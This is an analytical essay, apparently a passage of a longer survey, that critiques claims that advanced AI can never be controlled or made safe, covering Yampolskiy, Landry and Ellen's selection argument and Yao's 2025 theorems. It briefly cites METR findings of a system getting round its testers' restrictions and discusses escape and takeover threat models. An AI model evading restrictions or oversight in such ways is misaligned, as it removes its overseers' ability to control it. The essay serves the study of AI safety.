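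Theorists might also study the steps separately. The argument needs all four, so a sceptic can defeat it by refuting one step in a model of that step alone. Kovarik and colleagues accept that separate, manageable models could be informative. Supporting the argument this way would be harder, because the steps would all have to be true in the same world. One model might describe an agent with a reason to disrupt its surroundings, and another an agent with the power to escape restrictions, but these might be quite different agents.

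Existing systems can provide evidence about some steps without risking extinction. METR's findings support the first step and give a small example of a system getting round restrictions in ways its testers hadn't prevented. They provide no evidence that an agent would dismantle the environment people need. Even a proof of the whole hypothesis would apply only to unlimited optimisation, which may be physically impossible, so people would still need to know how much optimisation is too much.

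## The claim that no safe solution exists

Kovarik and colleagues took no position on whether powerful AI would cause human extinction, but other writers think they can already show that no advanced AI will ever be safe. A single safe design would refute this claim, so their proofs have to cover every design anyone could build.

### Yampolskiy's unsolvable sub-problems

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) points out that safety researchers assume people can control highly capable machines, although nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that they can. Computer scientists usually check whether a problem belongs to a known unsolvable class before they try to solve it, and Yampolskiy does this for control. To control a superintelligence, people would have to predict what it will do, verify its programs and combine many people's values into one goal. Theorems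 show that tasks of this kind have no general solution, so he concludes that full control is impossible.

This conclusion follows only if control requires the general solution. Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem, which Yampolskiy applied to human values in a 2021 paper, illustrates the point. Suppose three people rank three policies as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle. Arrow proved that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. Now add a fourth option, human extinction, which all three people rank last. Any rule that respects unanimous preferences will also rank it last. An AI system that has to avoid extinction doesn't need a complete ranking of everything else. It would need one to settle every dispute fairly, which elections don't do either.

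The same applies to undecidability, since controlling one system means judging only that system's programs. Yampolskiy himself says that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses can be verified from its source code and is fully controllable and safe.

His best defence is that he is discussing superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Designers choose the first program, but the system writes the later ones, so nobody can count on those being easy to judge. This is a serious difficulty, but designers could still allow only successors from a class they can check, as the Linux verifier does for small programs. Nobody knows whether a system restricted in this way could become superintelligent, and the general theorems don't settle it.

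Yampolskiy chose this worst case because a method that could handle it would also handle easier ones. That is true, but an impossibility proof for the hardest case leaves the easier cases open. He says that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case anyway, but that is a prediction about what people will build.

Yampolskiy also sets a very strict requirement for safety. He writes that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe, and that where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". Extinction either happens or it doesn't, but its probability can be high or low. A constant yearly risk makes extinction almost certain in the long run, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never reaches 2%, even though no year is completely safe. To show that people can't keep the total risk low, he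 would have to prove a limit on how fast the yearly risk can fall.

Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for the first. The theorems he relies on are impossibility results in that sense, but the step from them to the control of AI is closer to the second.

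### Machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a different argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence. Ellen presents it in *The Control Problem* and credits Landry, his mentor, with the underlying reasoning. They argue that if machinery can repair, replace and improve its own parts without human help, natural selection among those parts will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if the system starts with exactly the right goals.

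*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped edit, breaks the argument into nine steps. Its author takes no position on whether the argument is correct.

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system can completely sense, model and control its surroundings | Physical limit, hard to dispute |
| 2 | Machinery that modifies itself has effects it can't foresee | Empirical |
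| 3 | Some of those effects make some components favour their own growth | Empirical |
| 4 | Selection favours these components over those that serve the original goals | Follows if components pass on their differences when they copy themselves |
| 5 | Preventing this takes more control than any system can have | Presented as a limit in principle, without proof |
| 6 | Components that serve their own needs gradually replace the others | Follows from the earlier steps |
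| 7 | Machines and living things need incompatible conditions | Empirical |
| 8 | Machines that sustain themselves outcompete living things | Empirical |
| 9 | The system eventually destroys all biological life | Conclusion |

In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, Ellen defines alignment as, at a minimum, a guarantee that the probability of the system causing human extinction stays below some low level. He and Landry claim that no system can meet even this standard over the long term, so their argument still applies if we accept a small risk.

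The evidence for step 7 is that factories make silicon wafers using temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. But people can live near such factories because the dangerous conditions stay inside. The argument requires machines to spread those conditions across the planet, which they would do only if nothing held them back, so step 7 depends on step 5.

Ellen argues for step 5 on the grounds that selection works through far more effects than a controller can track. A controller has to detect, model and correct an effect with limited sensors and computing power. Selection works through any physical effect that helps a component to persist or multiply, whether or not anything detects it. More intelligence doesn't solve this problem, he argues, because it requires more components, which can interact in more ways.

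A small calculation shows what is missing. Suppose some components have drifted away from the original goals. In each generation they multiply by 1 + s relative to the others, and the controller then removes a fraction c of them. While they are rare, their share of all components is multiplied by about

(1 + s)(1 − c)

per generation. If s is 10% and c is 20%, this factor is 0.88, so the share shrinks. If one component in a million newly drifts in each generation, the share levels off at about eight in a million. If c is only 5%, the factor is 1.045, and the share doubles about every 16 generations until the drifted components dominate. The controller can therefore succeed without tracking every effect, provided it removes harmful components faster than they spread.

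Landry and Ellen could reply that selection favours exactly the components that the controller misses, for which c is zero. This is the strongest version of their argument. It requires harmful changes to stay hidden until they are too widespread to reverse, but changes that threaten all life on Earth would have large effects, which are usually easier to detect. The changes could still stay hidden long enough, depending on the particular machines and detectors.

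The summary supports step 5 by comparing a gas with three bodies orbiting each other. The gas's pressure is predictable because the movements of its atoms average out, whereas tiny errors in a forecast of the three bodies' motion grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, a superintelligence can't foresee the results of its actions. But controlling a system doesn't always require long forecasts. Spacecraft stay in unstable orbits by making small, regular corrections, each based on a short forecast.

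### The exchange with critics

Several readers of the summary agreed that step 5 was the crux, and one asked for a link to its proof. A proponent replied that people had to understand the argument in outline before the formal reasoning, and offered an informal summary instead. Ellen reports that a reader of *The Control Problem* also thought the claim that evolution would overwhelm control was "more asserted than proven".

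A commenter called Mitchell accepted that the physical needs of machines would exert some pressure, but not that this pressure would always decide the outcome. He thought some minds in some worlds would manage the pressure and others wouldn't, and that it would be easy to construct toy worlds in which they did. (The calculation with c at 20% describes one.) He asked what made the real world different. Ellen answered that control covers only a tiny part of the effects that selection can act on. In a longer explanation, Ellen said that critics would first have to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for a machine to model. This puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because someone who claims that every possible system will fail has to rule out the manageable cases.

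Mitchell also suggested safeguards with so many backups that disaster would require all of them to fail at once. Ellen replied that this works for aircraft software because engineers know what they need to protect, but a system that keeps learning and rebuilding itself will start working in ways its safeguards weren't designed for. This is a good reason to distrust fixed safeguards. However, the argument covers only machinery that can survive without people, so it doesn't apply to an AI system that depends on people for its chips and repairs, at least while that dependence lasts.

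Another reader observed that people run very complicated systems with low failure rates by keeping backups and staying well within safe limits. A defender of the argument cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even after two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. This example shows that control is imperfect, which is step 1, but one accident can't establish that errors build up faster than anyone can correct them, which step 5 requires.

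Critics also questioned the timescale. One suspected that the proofs relied on infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens. The summary's author denied this, and Landry has estimated that the process would take less than 500 years.

The most interesting objection is that an aligned superintelligence would shut itself down before it became dangerous, as a villager bitten by a werewolf would kill himself if he knew he would turn into a monster and kill everyone he loves. The superintelligence would care about people and would understand Landry and Ellen's argument at least as well as they do. A defender of the argument replied that the system might not stay aligned for long enough, or might have other goals. But the argument is supposed to work even for a system that starts out aligned, and such a system might need only a short time to act. If the objection is right, it defeats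 the prediction of extinction, but it doesn't show that people can build a superintelligence that is both safe and lasting.

### A theorem about the volume of safe policies

Two preprints from 2025 claim to prove mathematically that no safe solution exists. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) begins with a supposed paradox. It argues that developers use machine learning because they can't list every rule for behaving well, but that to teach a network those rules they would need a comprehensive set of examples, which they could produce only if they had the list. The same argument would prove that networks can't learn to recognise handwriting, since nobody can list every way to write a 7. Networks learn from incomplete examples, though they may generalise wrongly.

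Yao then presents five mathematical "pillars of impossibility". The first is about policies, which turn inputs into outputs. A policy is perfectly safe if it does no harm on any input. According to the theorem, the parameter settings that make a ReLU network robustly safe have measure zero, meaning they fill no volume in the space of all settings. A line drawn on a dartboard also has measure zero, so a random dart has zero probability of landing exactly on it.

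The proof defines a safety margin, the distance from the network's possible inputs to the nearest point at which its decision changes. A network is robustly safe if its margin is at least ε. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the safe settings do fill some volume. Then there is a safe setting whose immediate surroundings are almost entirely safe.
2. The margin varies continuously with the settings, and a small step in the right direction will reduce it.
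3. There are therefore unsafe settings arbitrarily close by, which contradicts step 1.

Step 3 doesn't follow. If the margin is 2ε, a small enough change in the settings can't bring it below ε. Even if every safe setting had unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it, that wouldn't be a contradiction. Every irrational number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, for example, but the fractions have a total length of zero, so almost every number is irrational.

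The theorem is also false as stated. One counterexample is a network with one unit, ReLU(wx + b), where x is between 0 and 1 and any output above 1 is harmful. If w and b are both between −0.4 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.8 and the margin is at least 0.5. These values of w and b form a square of area 0.64.

Yao goes on to argue that training will never find a safe policy. This doesn't follow from measure zero either, because a training path can cross a set of measure zero, just as anyone who walks from one country to another crosses a border that has no area. Yao therefore relies on three axioms. The first is that the safe set has a dimension below n − 1, where n is the number of parameters. This excludes sets that act like borders, but it doesn't follow from measure zero. The second, a standard assumption, is that the random starting settings are spread smoothly, so that training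 almost never begins inside the safe set. The third is that a training path that begins outside almost never meets a set of such low dimension, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

The axiom about paths is reasonable for a path unrelated to the safe set, but training follows a loss function. Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, its loss is x² + y², and the only safe setting is (0, 0). This single point has a low enough dimension to satisfy Yao's axiom about dimension. If training follows the slope of the loss continuously from a distance of 1, the remaining distance after time t is e^(−2t). The path never reaches the safe setting, but it is within a billionth of it by t = 10.4. Training in separate steps of size ½ reaches it exactly in one step. The outcome depends on whether low loss coincides with safety, which is the problem of imperfect proxies, and the volume of the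 safe set is little evidence about that.

Yao's simulation illustrates that the result depends heavily on how strict the safety requirement is. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of harm below 1%. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but random sampling would almost certainly have found no policies from a set of measure zero. When a risk below 1% is allowed, the supposedly measure-zero set of safe policies becomes large enough that random sampling finds one about once in 270 attempts.

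A 1% risk is far too high for many purposes, and Yao has a good argument for strict limits. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions will cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. But the theorem meant to extend the results from perfect safety to small error rates wrongly assumes that every policy that meets a loose limit also meets a stricter one, when only the reverse is true.

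The second pillar, on the difficulty of verification, also does not cover the error rate of one in a billion that Yao expects society to demand. For inputs of m bits, the proof applies only to permitted error rates below 1 in 2ᵐ. One in a billion is below that limit only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can test all 537 million 29-bit inputs.

### A theorem about sudden changes in output

The main theorem in Yao's *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) is the broader claim that catastrophic failures are inevitable in any universal approximator that is useful for real tasks. A universal approximator is a type of network that, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like.

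In this theorem, a catastrophe is an abrupt change in output caused by a tiny change in input, and a network is safe at an input if no such change occurs nearby. This definition has little to do with harm. It would count a thermostat correctly turning the heating on at 19 degrees as a catastrophe, because the output changes abruptly. A system that gives the same deadly instruction for every input would count as safe.

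Yao argues that almost all smooth functions are full of such catastrophes, and that real tasks require functions of this kind. The evidence for the second claim is adversarial examples, inputs altered imperceptibly to make a network give a wrong answer. Universal approximators can represent catastrophic functions, so Yao concludes that any useful approximator must contain catastrophes.

The last step does not follow, because what a type of network can represent does not determine what a particular trained network does. For example, the same type can also represent a function that always outputs zero. The evidence from adversarial examples is weak too. People still classify the altered pictures correctly, so the errors may come from how the network learned the task rather than from the task itself.

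A numerical version of the theorem says that the share of inputs at which a network is safe is at most

K · exp(−αC/δᵈ),

where C is the size of the network, δ is the size of the change in input, d is the number of input dimensions, and K and α are constants. We can check this with a network that has a trillion weights, all set to zero. Its output never changes, so it is safe at every input, but the formula gives a share of practically zero. The formula also moves in the wrong direction. A smaller disturbance should leave more inputs safe, whereas the bound falls as δ gets smaller.

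Yao calculates from a related formula that a network with two inputs must have a size of at most about 0.00003 for 99% of its inputs to be safe, and infers that no non-trivial network meets this limit. That limit would exclude even a single ReLU unit with a weight of 1, whose output never changes by more than its input does.

Adversarial examples are a real problem, and Yao is right that good performance on ordinary inputs does not guarantee good performance when someone searches for inputs that cause failures. Yao also accepts that random inputs rarely cause these failures.

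Neither paper reports having passed peer review. In June 2025, Yao wrote that the first paper's core theorems were being formally verified in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The second paper mentions no formal verification. A computer check could not confirm the measure-zero theorem as stated, because the one-unit network is a counterexample.

### From impossibility to policy

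*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* connects policy to how difficult AI safety is. If safety is easy, governments should avoid interfering with the market. If it is difficult but achievable, researchers should look hard for solutions, and developers may have to slow down to give them time. If it is impossible or unreasonably difficult, people should stop progress towards superintelligence. Ellen already favours restricting AI development. He has described working with artists, environmentalists and military veterans on lawsuits and lobbying against AI companies' use of data, the environmental damage from their computing and the misuse of their models.

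Yao offers three options in *The Alignment Trap* and doesn't call for a halt. People could limit what AI systems can do, accept risks that nobody can rule out, or invent systems that are safe by construction. The third option would be impossible if no safe system could exist. The question in the second preprint is how people can "operate safely" alongside systems they can't fully control. If they can do that, a safe solution exists in the ordinary sense of "safe".

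Critics often reply that one safe system is enough. This answers arguments based on general theorems, such as Yampolskiy's, but not Landry and Ellen's claim that every self-sustaining system will fail. A developer who relies on this reply also needs a way to stop others from building an unsafe system.

Others reply that people accept small risks from every technology and could do the same with AI. They would still have to show that the risk is small. A proof that nobody can guarantee safety doesn't establish the size of the risk, which could be one in a billion or one in two.

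Yampolskiy's original complaint, that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, therefore still holds even though the proofs fail. Finding a mistake in an impossibility argument doesn't show that control is possible, and the lack of a valid impossibility proof isn't enough reason to deploy a superintelligence.

The case for halting development doesn't depend on control being impossible. Someone who thinks that control is possible but that nobody yet knows how to achieve it can support a halt until researchers find out. A proof of impossibility would add a reason to make the halt permanent, since more research could never make superintelligence safe. One commenter on *The Control Problem* took the more modest position that researchers should keep improving partial solutions, or show where improvement is impossible, before anyone builds systems too powerful to "at least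 mostly align".
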